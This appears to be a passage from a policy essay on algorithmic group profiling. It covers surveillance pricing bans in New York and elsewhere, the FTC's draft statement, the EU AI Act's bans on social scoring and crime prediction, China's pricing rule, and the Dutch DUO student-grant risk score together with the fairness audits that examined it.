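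Language models make it easy to assess each applicant individually, which brings the two complaints in this debate into conflict. A model can read all 2,404 applications in full, including the covering letters that a tired recruiter would skip. An applicant might get a more individual assessment than any employer has given her before. But if the other employers use the same model, or one that makes similar mistakes, she might get the same careful but mistaken assessment from all of them.

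An employer can't tell whether the applicants it rejects are also being rejected everywhere else. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different companies' hiring biases match. Bommasani and colleagues note that American agencies are allowed to investigate only certain characteristics, such as race and age, and collect data in a form that doesn't let them follow one person across employers. They suggest that agencies get such records from the vendors, which often already have them. The records would need strict protection, because other employers might want to buy a list of people whom many employers have turned down.

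## The case for banning or limiting particular uses

Individual review is affordable for only some decisions. Some scholars and legislators therefore now ask what companies and officials should be allowed to do in each setting, instead of looking for one right that covers every kind of profiling. For example, a city council can ban shops from setting prices by a customer's web browser without deciding whether that browser's users deserve protection as a group.

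### Different standards for insurance, shopping and policing

Zuiderveen Borgesius defends this approach in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020). He thinks regulating algorithmic decisions in general would not be useful, because a chess computer and a credit score have too little in common. Even among systems that judge people, what counts as unfair depends on the setting. Criminal law has the presumption of innocence, while shopping has freedom of contract, which lets a seller charge more or less what it likes. Insurance depends on pooling risks, which matters little in most other sectors.

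His example of a predictive model is the statement that 80% of people in a certain postcode pay their bills late. The statement is equally accurate whether a lender, an advertiser or the police use it, but its errors do different amounts of harm. A lender that refuses everyone who lives there also refuses the 20% who pay on time. If an advertiser uses it to decide who sees an advertisement for watches, those 20% lose almost nothing. If the police used it to decide whose home to search, even a much smaller share of mistakes would be intolerable.

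Mistakes also correct themselves more easily in some sectors than in others. A shop that overcharges people may lose them to a rival, but people can't switch to another police force. If the police send extra patrols to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average crime rate, they will record more crime there than elsewhere, and the records will then seem to justify more patrols.

Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests asking, for each sector, what its existing rules are for, what could go wrong when software makes the decisions, and whether current law leaves an important risk unaddressed. The Dutch house-number example shows how this might work. Insurance law lets insurers charge by risk, but dividing customers into very small risk groups can make insurance unaffordable for some people, and discrimination law does not address that risk when no protected ground is involved. A legislature could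 respond by limiting the predictors that car insurers may use, without having to decide at the same time what online shops may do.

Zuiderveen Borgesius compares this with the industrial revolution, which no single statute could have regulated. Countries passed separate laws on work safety, consumer protection and the environment. General rules, such as the duty to take reasonable care, also applied to factories, and he would keep their modern counterparts. He wants authorities to enforce discrimination and data protection law better, and legislators to add sector rules where those laws fall short.

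### New York's two bans on surveillance pricing

New York's state legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing in June 2026, and the New York City Council passed a similar one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. Both bills define surveillance pricing as pricing that an algorithm sets, at least in part, by using personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same goods or services.

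The state bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), defines its terms broadly. Personal data include anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device, and an algorithm can be a simple rule that a person wrote. An online shop that charged users of one browser $55 and everyone else $50 would probably break the law, regardless of who those users are or how well the browser predicts what they will pay. The shop might argue that a browser used by millions of people identifies nobody. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, proposed a definition to the city council that would have ruled out this argument by expressly covering groups of consumers.

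The state bill still lets a shop reward members of a loyalty programme. The shop may also base a discount on a customer's past purchases there, as long as it says so and doesn't combine them with other data. It may offer lower prices to broad classes of people, such as teachers or pensioners, if the customers identify themselves. So a shop could give 10% off to a woman who says she is 70, but not to a woman whose age its software has guessed from her browsing. The legislature's decision to stop shops using inferred status to set a price is a small part of what Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted from a right to reasonable inferences, and it is enforceable because no judge has to consider whether the inference was reasonable.

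The exemptions matter more for the other people in this debate. The state bill doesn't apply to insurers, so the householder at 10A would pay the same premium as before. It also exempts prices and terms based on an evaluation of creditworthiness, so Nadia's lender could still consider her typing. The electricity deposit would probably fall under the same exemption, because it is a term the company sets by predicting who will pay. Only the browser price would clearly be illegal.

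New York's attorney general would enforce the state ban. Courts could order companies to compensate customers and pay up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Under the city ban, the consumer protection department could fine companies up to $1,000 for each transaction that violates it (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). A shop that overcharged 10,000 customers by $5 each would gain $50,000 and risk $10 million in city fines. At the maximum fine, the shop would lose money if the city caught more than one overcharge in 200.

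*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026), an account of the bill's text, reports that companies offering custom discounts must also let customers ask which personal data they considered in setting a price, and how. A business with fewer than 15 locations nationwide that trades mainly in person in the city can avoid a fine for its first violation by correcting it and refunding customers within 30 days.

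Neither ban was in force by mid-November. The state bill had awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature for months, as Smalley (2026) reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, and its supporters feared she would weaken it before signing. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) listed the city bill as awaiting the mayor's decision. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had welcomed its passage, and a city bill becomes law after 30 days if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it. Companies would have a year to prepare once the bill became law.

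### Other American bans

Seattle was the first American city to pass such a ban, which became law in October 2026. Maryland and Connecticut had acted earlier that year, according to Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026). New Jersey followed on 23 July with a law about groceries. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) called it one of the strongest in the country.

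New Jersey's law also lets customers sue, unlike New York's bills, which rely on public officials. This helps when officials are busy or unwilling to act, but few people would go to court alone over a few dollars on their shopping. The right to sue matters mainly if lawyers can bring one case for thousands of customers, which is why businesses dislike it. NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, warned about private lawsuits. EPIC asked the council to allow them.

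A law limited to groceries follows the sector approach closely, because people have to eat and many have only one or two shops within reach. But it creates some odd boundaries, since it can stop a supermarket from charging a large family more for milk while leaving a hotel free to charge more to a guest who has to attend a funeral.

California has also considered a ban. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in June, Schwartz (2026) supported it in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. However, EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, published in November, did not list California among the places with bans. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), California's attorney general is examining whether the state's privacy law already limits the practice.

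### Telling customers instead

New York has a milder law, which took effect in November 2025. A company that sets a personalised price must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The attorney general must warn the company and give it time to comply before seeking up to $1,000 per violation. She doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, according to *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (2025). She has told companies that the law covers higher prices based on a customer's zip code, so it applies to at least some pricing by group.

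The customer sees the same notice whether the shop considered her address, her browser or her last ten purchases, and whether it raised or lowered the price, so she can shop elsewhere but can't tell what to change. About seven months after the law took effect, the legislature voted to replace the notice with the ban.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, explained in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) that Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised prices outright. But it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, the draft would have companies disclose that a price is personalised, what the personalisation is based on and what types of data they used. Telling a customer only that her price is "specially selected" would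 probably mislead her.

This comes close to giving reasons, and it fits Wachter's concern with control. A customer who knows that a shop looks at her earlier purchases can correct a mistake, use a private browsing window or go to a competitor. The FTC compares this with American credit law, which requires a lender to tell a borrower when it charges her more because of a credit report.

The FTC's own examples show where disclosure would not be enough. They include:

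- a ride to hospital that costs more because the passenger seems to have a medical emergency
- a hotel room that costs more because the guest is travelling to a funeral
- milk that costs more because several children live in the household
- a security camera that costs more because the customer has recently been the victim of a crime
- a taxi ride that costs more because the passenger has no rival app on her phone

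After reading the notice, the passenger without a rival app could install one, and the parent could perhaps buy milk elsewhere. But the patient has no time to compare prices, so the notice would only tell her that the company is taking advantage of her emergency. The draft takes no position on whether such prices would still be unfair if the company disclosed them fully. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues that the FTC should also limit harmful uses of data.

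The draft's second weakness is that the duty to disclose depends on what customers expect. The FTC excludes insurance and credit on the grounds that their prices have to reflect each person's risk and that people know this. If personalised prices became normal in shops, people would come to expect them there too, and companies would have less to disclose. Wachter and Mittelstadt rejected the idea that a practice becomes acceptable because people have come to expect it.

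The FTC approved the draft policy statement 2–0, and the comment period closed in September, but no final version had appeared by mid-November. Even a final statement would not bind courts. In October, the FTC also ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

### Social scoring under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The bans have applied since February 2025, and two of them concern group profiling.

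The EU AI Act restricts social scoring by both companies and governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people, or groups of people, over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the people did, or that happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

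These words fit algorithmic groups better than anything in the EU's discrimination directives, because they mention groups and inferred traits and don't require a protected ground. How much they prohibit depends largely on how strictly courts read "unrelated" and "disproportionate". The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines give some examples from insurance and credit. A life insurer would break the ban if it used an AI system to raise premiums based on unrelated spending data obtained from a bank. A car insurer may use data from a device in the car to charge a reckless driver more, provided that the increase is proportionate to how he drives. Ordinary credit scores based on income, expenses and debts are also allowed.

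The €1,000 electricity deposit falls between these examples. The company found its profile with software that learns from data, so it probably used an AI system. A rule that an employee wrote by hand would probably not count as one, although New York's bill would cover it. The company classified a group by car, address and years of birth, which are personal characteristics, and the customer then received worse terms than her neighbours.

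The company has two good replies. The first is that it assessed her once, when she applied, and not over time, although it could hardly have built the profile without five years of records. The second is that it asked about her car on its own application form, so the data came from the same context as the decision. The second reply would fail if the company had bought the information from a car dealer, and its case would then be much like that of the life insurer with the bank data.

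Even if the context is the same, she can argue that the deposit is disproportionate. It is 20 times the expected loss, and nothing she has done explains it, since buying a car is not misconduct. The company would reply that it might be left with a debt of €1,000. The case against the deposit seems reasonable but far from certain, and it is much stronger if the data came from elsewhere. A deposit based on her own unpaid bills would almost certainly be lawful.

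National authorities enforce the ban and take complaints from anyone. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. As with the American bans, the customer would still have to suspect that a profile exists, but she would not need to know whether its members share an ethnicity.

### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of someone's personality to predict whether she will commit a crime. The Act's preamble lists characteristics that are not enough by themselves, such as place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The police therefore could not use the electricity company's profile to decide which residents are likely to commit fraud. The company may still be able to use it to predict who will leave a debt, because failing to pay a bill is normally not a crime.

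This is the clearest example of the sector argument in any of these laws. Someone's car and postcode may be enough to justify a slightly higher tariff but not to make that person a suspect. According to the preamble, this is because people should be judged on what they have actually done. The presumption of innocence doesn't depend on how accurate predictions are, so better statistics can't override it, even if past conduct is also a statistical predictor, as Schauer would reply.

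The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. If a witness has seen a woman leave a burgled house, for example, the police can use software to help assess her involvement. The word "solely" also limits the ban and, as in Article 22 of the GDPR, leaves open how much an officer has to add before the system is only assisting him.

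The ban also generally doesn't apply to forecasts about places, such as a forecast that burglaries will increase in a certain street, because they make no prediction about a particular person. Yet the police will stop and watch the people who live there more often, which can lead to the feedback that Zuiderveen Borgesius describes. Article 5 therefore does much less to protect a group from extra police attention than to protect a person from suspicion based on her group.

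### China's ban on unreasonable price differences

China regulates price differences more broadly than New York does. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions based on personal information to be transparent and to produce fair results. It also forbids companies from using such decisions to give people unreasonably different prices or other terms of trade. Those terms could include a deposit, so the electricity customer might have a better claim in China than in New York.

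The law addresses complaints by Chinese consumers about "big data killing the familiar", their phrase for apps charging regular customers more than new ones. Regular customers are a good example of an algorithmic group because they come from every part of society and share only a tendency not to look elsewhere.

What Article 24 prohibits depends on what counts as "unreasonable". It doesn't list permitted discounts, so a court or regulator has to decide whether, say, a lower first price for new customers is a normal promotion or a penalty for loyalty. Article 24 therefore resembles the open justification test that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius propose, but it applies only to trade and has no list of grounds.

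A lawsuit from before the law took effect shows how much the evidence matters. A member of the travel site Ctrip, identified as Ms Hu, paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room and discovered when she left that the hotel's own price was about 1,378 yuan. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing awarded her compensation that included three times the difference. The court relied on consumer law against misleading customers, so she could win without showing how Ctrip's software had treated other members, though many people celebrated the ruling as a victory over algorithmic pricing.

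In Changsha, a customer of the delivery app Meituan sued after another person paid one yuan less for delivery of the same meal from the same restaurant to the same address. The other person had ordered a few minutes later, and the court rejected the claim, accepting that delivery fees change with demand. The court may well have been right, but a customer with only two receipts can hardly ever prove that the difference came from his profile rather than the time of day.

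The 2021 law helps such claimants a little. If a company's handling of personal information harms someone, the company must pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. In serious cases, regulators can also fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover. Since July 2024, a separate consumer regulation has forbidden sellers to charge different prices for the same thing, under the same conditions, without the consumer's knowledge. That rule is closer to the FTC's approach, because a seller might be able to comply by telling consumers that prices differ.

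### How the rules differ

None of these rules requires a claimant to show a protected ground. They differ mainly in what they forbid and exempt.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves out | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State and City bills | Using personal data to set different prices for the same thing | Insurance, creditworthiness and listed discounts | Attorney general (state); consumer department (city) |
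| New York's 2025 law | Personalised prices without a short notice | Insurers and many financial companies | Attorney general, after a warning |
| FTC draft statement | Unexplained personalised prices where customers expect uniform ones | Markets where people expect prices to vary by person | FTC, under existing law |
| EU AI Act, social scoring | Unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context treatment based on a score | Evaluation for a lawful, specific purpose | National authorities |
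| EU AI Act, crime prediction | Predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone | Support for human assessment based on facts | National authorities |
| China, Article 24 | Unreasonable differences in prices and terms | Reasonable differences | Regulators and courts |

New York's bills forbid a type of input, whereas China's law forbids an unreasonable result. A shop or an inspector can check fairly easily whether the shop's pricing software receives personal data, but would find it much harder to predict what a court will consider unreasonable. However, New York's clearer rule also bans personalised prices that nobody would mind, unless the legislature has exempted them.

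### Lost discounts

Business groups have focused on the discounts that shoppers would lose. The Business Council of New York State (2026) gives the example of a shopper who puts a winter coat in her online basket and leaves without buying it. The shop might now email her an extra 10% off, but the state bill would prohibit this because the discount is for her alone and is based on her browsing history, which is personal data.

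The objection seems correct on this point. Under the Assembly's text, a shop may advertise a discount to win back a customer only if the discount is available to people generally or fits one of the permitted types. Suppose the coat costs $200. The shop could offer it for $180 to everyone, or to everyone who joins its mailing list, but many people who were willing to pay full price would then save $20. The shop may therefore prefer to offer no discount, leaving the hesitant shopper to pay $200 or go without.

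Supporters can reply that other shoppers pay $200 today only because they don't know that leaving the coat in the basket brings a discount. A ban might lead the shop to set a single price between the full and discounted ones. The New York City Council has also stressed that shops can still offer promotions and loyalty rewards. This is a good answer for most familiar discounts, but not for the one on the coat. To save such offers, a legislature could allow discounts based on an abandoned basket, much as it allowed those based on earlier purchases.

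It would be harder to allow all discounts and forbid only higher prices. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, asked the FTC how it would tell a discount from a higher price, and suggested comparing each price with the shop's real internal baseline. But a shop that wanted to charge inattentive customers more could raise its baseline to $220 and give everyone else $20 off. New York's bill tries to prevent this by defining the reference price as one the shop has openly offered to the public for a substantial and recent period, and by requiring the shop to offer the same discount to everyone who meets the published conditions.

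Businesses also object to following several sets of rules. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) points out that the state and city bills allow somewhat different discounts and that a company might face penalties under both. It predicts that companies would stop all data-based pricing in New York to be safe. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, also warned of a patchwork of city rules. This is a reason to adopt one good state or national law, but it isn't an argument that the practice should be legal. A Consumer Reports analyst hopes that companies will respond to the patchwork by applying the strictest rules nationwide.

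### Evasion and hidden prices

A company can often get much the same result without breaking a ban. New York's bills would not stop a travel site from showing Mac users more expensive hotels, as Orbitz did, because the bills cover only charging different prices for the same thing. A shop could likewise put its cheapest toaster on the fifth page for customers who seem to be in a hurry.

A company could also profile places instead of people. Suppose a supermarket chain finds that customers in one district rarely have a car and will pay 5% more. If it raises every price in its branch there, all customers in the shop see the same prices, and the chain has used no data linked to any of them. People in the district pay more because of their group's average, as Vedder feared would happen with insurers that profiled whole streets. But an online shop that set the higher prices using the postcode in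 a customer's account would break the law. The title of Campbell (2026), *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*, indicates that the legislature also did not ban digital shelf labels. A branch with such labels could raise its prices at times when a certain type of customer tends to come in.

Some of this evasion is less harmful than what it replaces. When everyone in the shop can see a price, customers can compare it with others and complain, and the chain may lose the customers in the district who have cars. Still, the objection to burdening poor households applies whether or not the software used personal data.

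Detection is the larger problem. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says that shoppers see only the price in their own browser, so they can hardly know that others pay less. An investigator can load the same page in two browsers and compare the prices, but if the price depends on a hundred features of a customer's history, she would need many realistic accounts. The price might also change with demand between tests, as in the Meituan case.

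Public authorities have better tools. They can order a company to hand over its pricing records, as the FTC has done, and a former employee can tell them where to look. The right the city gives customers to ask which data a company considered might also help, if enough customers used it and compared the answers. A ban is easier to enforce than a disclosure rule in one respect. Under a ban, when an inspector finds that personal data flow into a shop's pricing software, the shop has to point to a permitted discount. Under a disclosure rule, the inspector must also judge whether the notice was clear and complete.

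Saunders doesn't think the practice is very common yet among mainstream retailers, and many of the companies suspected of using it deny doing so. If they are telling the truth, a ban would burden them little, but it would also change little for now. The city council has said it wants protections in place before such pricing becomes widespread. Forbidding a practice is easier before companies depend on it, although legislators then have to guess what form it will take.

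### What falls between the sectors

These bans apply mainly to shopping, not to the decisions about jobs, education and immigration that most concern Wachter. New York's bills would protect someone buying shoes, but not a job applicant whom ten employers reject because of his eye movements. The reason may be more political than principled. Nearly every voter shops, and George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology calls the practice "viscerally offensive" to consumers.

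Hiring, credit and insurance have their own rules, as defenders of the sector approach can point out, but many of those rules depend on protected grounds or only require a company to explain its decision. A legislature that exempts insurers from a pricing ban because another law regulates them should check that the other law deals with the same problem. New York exempts insurers whether or not any rule prevents them from charging by house number.

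Some products also belong to more than one sector. A shop that lets customers pay for a $200 coat in four instalments is both selling clothes and lending money. The state bill would bar the shop from raising the coat's price because of a customer's browsing history, but the shop might still be able to refuse her the instalments, or charge more for them, if it presents this as an evaluation of creditworthiness. Courts would have to decide which part of the offer counts as the price.

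Sector rules are weakest against small disadvantages that add up. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks it may not matter much if somebody pays 10% extra for a T-shirt, but it becomes a problem if certain groups structurally pay more. Suppose a household pays 3% more than its neighbours for food, clothes, insurance and electricity, and spends $20,000 a year on them. It loses about $600 a year, but each sector's regulator sees only part of that loss and may reasonably decide that it is too small to pursue. To notice the total, someone would have to follow the household across all four sectors, using the kind of detailed personal record that the pricing bans are meant to discourage.

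## Are there harmed groups that protected grounds do not reach?

New York's pricing bills apply no matter who pays more, so nobody has to identify the overcharged customers. Under discrimination law, who they are matters a great deal. If the groups that profiling harms nearly always overlap with one sex, an age group or an ethnic minority, existing law could in principle protect them, and the remaining work is to find and prove the overlaps. If they often don't, a closed list of protected grounds leaves people unprotected however well the authorities enforce it.

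Wachter takes the second view, writing that links between algorithmic groups and protected ones are "rare in practice". By contrast, Prince and Schwarcz's argument about proxies, taken to its limit, implies that nearly every harmed group is a proxy for a protected one, because software finds substitutes for a protected trait whenever that trait predicts something useful.

The two sides may partly mean different things by a link to a protected ground. Almost any large group differs a little from the population. Suppose an advertising cluster has 100,000 members, of whom 51% are women, in a population that is half female. Chance would almost never produce this difference, so it is statistically significant, but a court would be unlikely to find that it puts women at a particular disadvantage. Most groups could therefore correlate with some protected ground, while few correlate strongly enough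 to win a case.

### How DUO chose which students to check

The best-documented case is from the Netherlands, where DUO, the government agency for student finance, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate.

DUO gave students points for age and distance from their parents' address, with more points for being younger and living closer. It added as many as 30 points depending on the student's registration history, then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education: 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. A 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from her parents started with 65 points,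 so she scored 78 in a basic vocational course and 52 at a university. If she lived 30 kilometres away, she scored 24 in the vocational course and 16 at the university.

Employees then went through the list for each region, starting with the highest scores, and chose students by hand. They considered, for example, how many people lived at an address relative to its size, and whether the student was staying with relatives. Their instructions excluded student houses. A contractor visited the chosen students or questioned their neighbours. If DUO concluded that a student didn't live at the address, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

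More than 350,000 students received a score, and DUO selected nearly 25,000 of them for a home visit. About 12,000 had a visit without further consequences, and about 10,000 had to repay money or pay a fine. DUO had also carried out up to 4,000 visits in pilots from 2009 to 2012.

### How auditors found the link with migration background

The formula doesn't include ethnicity, and lawyers provided the first evidence of a link. Journalists asked 70 of them about their clients, and 32 shared information on 376 court cases. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*, the vast majority of the students in these cases had a migrant background. Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* puts the share at 98% and reports that students won one case in four. Students who go to court may differ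 from the others, so these figures strongly suggested a link but did not measure it. The consultancy PwC then found that DUO had probably checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than their scores would suggest. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

Until May 2024, researchers worked from surnames and estimates rather than hard figures, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). That month, Statistics Netherlands supplied totals showing where students and their parents were born, without revealing any individual's origin. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, used these totals to follow the students who received the grant in February 2014 through each stage.

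| Students in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All 248,650 who received the grant | 22.0% |
| Rated high or very high risk | 36.0% |
| Selected by hand for a check | 63.2% |
| Checked, no misuse found | 45.5% |
| Checked, misuse found | 86.3% |

The score was linked to non-European background through education and distance from parents. In the lowest vocational courses, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. The share was above 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents (but not in the same postcode) and 11.1% among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. The score also penalised younger students. Students with a non-European background tended to be older, which weakened the link but did not cancel out the effects of education and distance.

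The score rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Employees then selected them for a check 6.2 times as often, so the manual step made the disparity much larger. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and suggested that instructions such as the exclusion of student houses may have contributed to this.

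An audit of only the software would have missed the disparity in who was selected in 2019. That year the score rated students with a non-European background as high risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin, partly because DUO didn't know where many of the former group's parents lived and so couldn't score those students. Employees still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

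DUO's checks of random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and education predicted misuse too poorly to justify using them in the score. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. The score therefore failed Schauer's first test, which requires a generalisation to have real statistical support.

The results of the home visits are harder to interpret. The 2014 figures imply that DUO found misuse by about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and about 17% of the others. Checking a group more often explains why it accounts for many of the cases, but not why DUO found misuse in a larger share of those checks. However, employees had looked at each student's living situation before choosing whom to visit, and nobody could examine whether the visits were biased. Algorithm Audit concluded that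 the random sample was too small to show whether misuse was more common among students with a non-European background.

### Compensation for everyone DUO selected

The education minister stopped the risk-based selection in June 2023, and DUO switched to random checks. In October 2024, a court in Overijssel threw out the evidence against one student because DUO had selected the student through a discriminatory process. Two weeks later, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2024) announced that it would reverse every fine and repayment that resulted from this process since 2012. The decision affected about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million plus administrative costs.

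In an April 2026 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026) also accepted that the state was liable for the harm. It offers €500 to students who only had a visit and €2,000 plus interest to those who had to pay. Students in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead, but they then lose the standard offer and may receive less. The ministry expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. A state commission on racism has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, as Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports.

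The compensation also goes to students without a migration background, such as a vocational student whose family has always lived in Utrecht, and to students who really were living at home. This is a good argument for relying on existing grounds, because proving one proxy helped everyone the profile had harmed. But it helped the student from Utrecht only because other vocational students happened to have foreign-born parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* says DUO also discriminated by socio-economic status. If vocational and university students had had the same origins, the score would have had just as little basis, but the argument that won in Overijssel would not have been available.

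### A search for badly treated groups without protected data

Most organisations cannot ask a statistics office for help, so in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. Their tool needs only each person's features and a measure of how the system treated them, in this case whether the system rated a student as high risk.

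The tool starts with all students in one cluster and splits them in two, grouping students who match on most features. It then tries to split the cluster in which treatment varies most, and repeats this step until any further split would leave a cluster below a minimum size. A search like this can turn up differences that are due to luck, so Holstege and colleagues built the clusters from 80% of the students and checked the differences on the other 20%. They also required stronger evidence because they were testing several clusters at once.

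For 2014, leaving out students whom DUO couldn't score, they found three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

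The tool did not use the last column, which Holstege and colleagues estimated afterwards from the official totals. The cluster that fared worst also had the highest estimated share of students of non-European origin, so the audit would have pointed investigators towards possible bias by origin. The 2019 data gave a similar result with two clusters.

But this was a fairly easy test. The tool received the same three features that DUO had used for most of the score, while a lender's model may use hundreds. The result also depends on the settings. An earlier run by Algorithm Audit required at least 25,000 students per cluster, and its worst cluster contained only students from the higher vocational levels, although DUO's formula was harsher on the lowest levels. In the later study, the smallest minimum cluster size the researchers tried for 2014 was 5,000, so a group of 100 students whom DUO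 always rated as high risk could not have formed its own cluster.

The tool also can't show whether a cluster is a proxy for a protected ground. Holstege and colleagues say it cannot establish unlawful discrimination and that experts must examine what it finds. Without the official totals, an auditor would have known that vocational students living near their parents fared badly, but not that many of them had a non-European background.

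The third cluster suggests that the two views are not complete opposites. About 59% of its members (some 20,700 students) had a Dutch or other European background. The score treated them as harshly as classmates with the same age, education, distance and registration history. The cluster was a proxy for migration background, but most of its members did not have the background that made the score unlawful.

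### The surcharge for a letter in the house number

Some Dutch car insurers charged extra if a customer's house number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. This surcharge is a common example of a criterion unrelated to any protected ground, but there is much less evidence about it than about DUO. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a page on car insurance premiums that the consumer association Consumentenbond published on 29 November 2017. The page documents the practice, but not who lives at such addresses. It is unclear whether anyone has tested for a link with ethnicity or another protected ground, or whether any insurer still adds the surcharge.

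A link between lettered house numbers and migration background seems likely. A house number often gets a letter when an owner divides the house into flats, so the residents may be younger or poorer than their neighbours, and poverty correlates with migration background. Statistics Netherlands could probably check this from a list of addresses, much as it did for DUO.

Suppose 5% of drivers live at an address with a letter, and 28% of those drivers have a non-European background, compared with 15% of other drivers. About 9% of drivers with such a background would then pay the surcharge, but only about 4% of the rest. The insurer would probably have to justify its rule, even though 72% of the people who pay more have no such background. If the shares were 16% and 15%, a discrimination claim would be weak. Until someone publishes the real figures, we can't tell whether discrimination law covers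 the house-number surcharge.

### How a disparity test can miss total exclusion

Even an auditor with data on protected grounds can miss a group that a system excludes completely. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for something, and the system rejects all 100 members of one group, 55 women and 45 men, and accepts everyone else. It then accepts 89% of the women and 91% of the men, a ratio of about 0.98. Under the four-fifths guideline, which American agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact, so this system passes easily. The difference is not statistically significant either, because chance would produce a gap this large about three times in ten.

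The system could pass the four-fifths test even if the group were much more lopsided. If all 100 people in the group were women, the system would accept 80% of women and 100% of men, giving a ratio of exactly 0.8, which is not below the threshold. A significance test would detect this disparity, but the four-fifths test would miss it because the system accepts the other 400 women.

An auditor who compared members of the group with non-members would find acceptance rates of 0% and 100%, which would be enough to show the disparity, but the auditor would have to know which group to check. Wachter is therefore right to worry that a disadvantage can disappear when a system uses mixed groups, at least for tests that compare only women with men.

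### Methods that protect many groups at once

Computer scientists have tried to solve this problem by checking a very large number of groups instead of a few. One approach, subgroup fairness, requires roughly equal acceptance rates for every group in a chosen collection, such as all groups that an auditor can define by combining certain features. For each group, the auditor multiplies its share of the applicants by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate:

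share of applicants × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| ≤ a chosen limit

In the example above, the excluded group makes up 10% of applicants, the overall acceptance rate is 90% and the group's rate is zero. The result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the system fails if the limit is 0.05.

Nobody can check all these groups one by one. Just 20 yes-or-no features produce about 3.5 billion combinations, since each feature can be yes, no or irrelevant. The usual solution is to train a second model to search for the group with the largest violation. The developer then corrects the first model and repeats the search until the second model finds no violation above the limit.

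Multicalibration is a related method that requires accurate predictions for each group rather than equal acceptance. If a model gives some members of a group a 10% risk of default, about 10% of those members should default. Suppose a lender predicts a 10% risk for 1,000 borrowers and 100 of them default, so the prediction is accurate overall. If 200 of the borrowers use a certain browser and only eight of those default, the lender has overestimated their risk by a factor of 2.5. Multicalibration would require a correction if the browser users are a group in the collection, whether or not they share a protected ground.

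Both methods are therefore useful for algorithmic groups, but neither can find a group that depends on information the auditor doesn't have. An audit can also miss small groups. If the 100 excluded people were among 100,000 applicants, the subgroup formula would give about 0.001, and the system would pass even though it rejected all of them. Lowering the limit would catch them but also produce more false alarms, because acceptance rates vary more by chance in small groups.

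Multicalibration also depends on recorded outcomes, and a lender has none for the people it rejected. If DUO had calibrated its score to the misuse it found through its own visits, any bias in those visits would have passed into the score.

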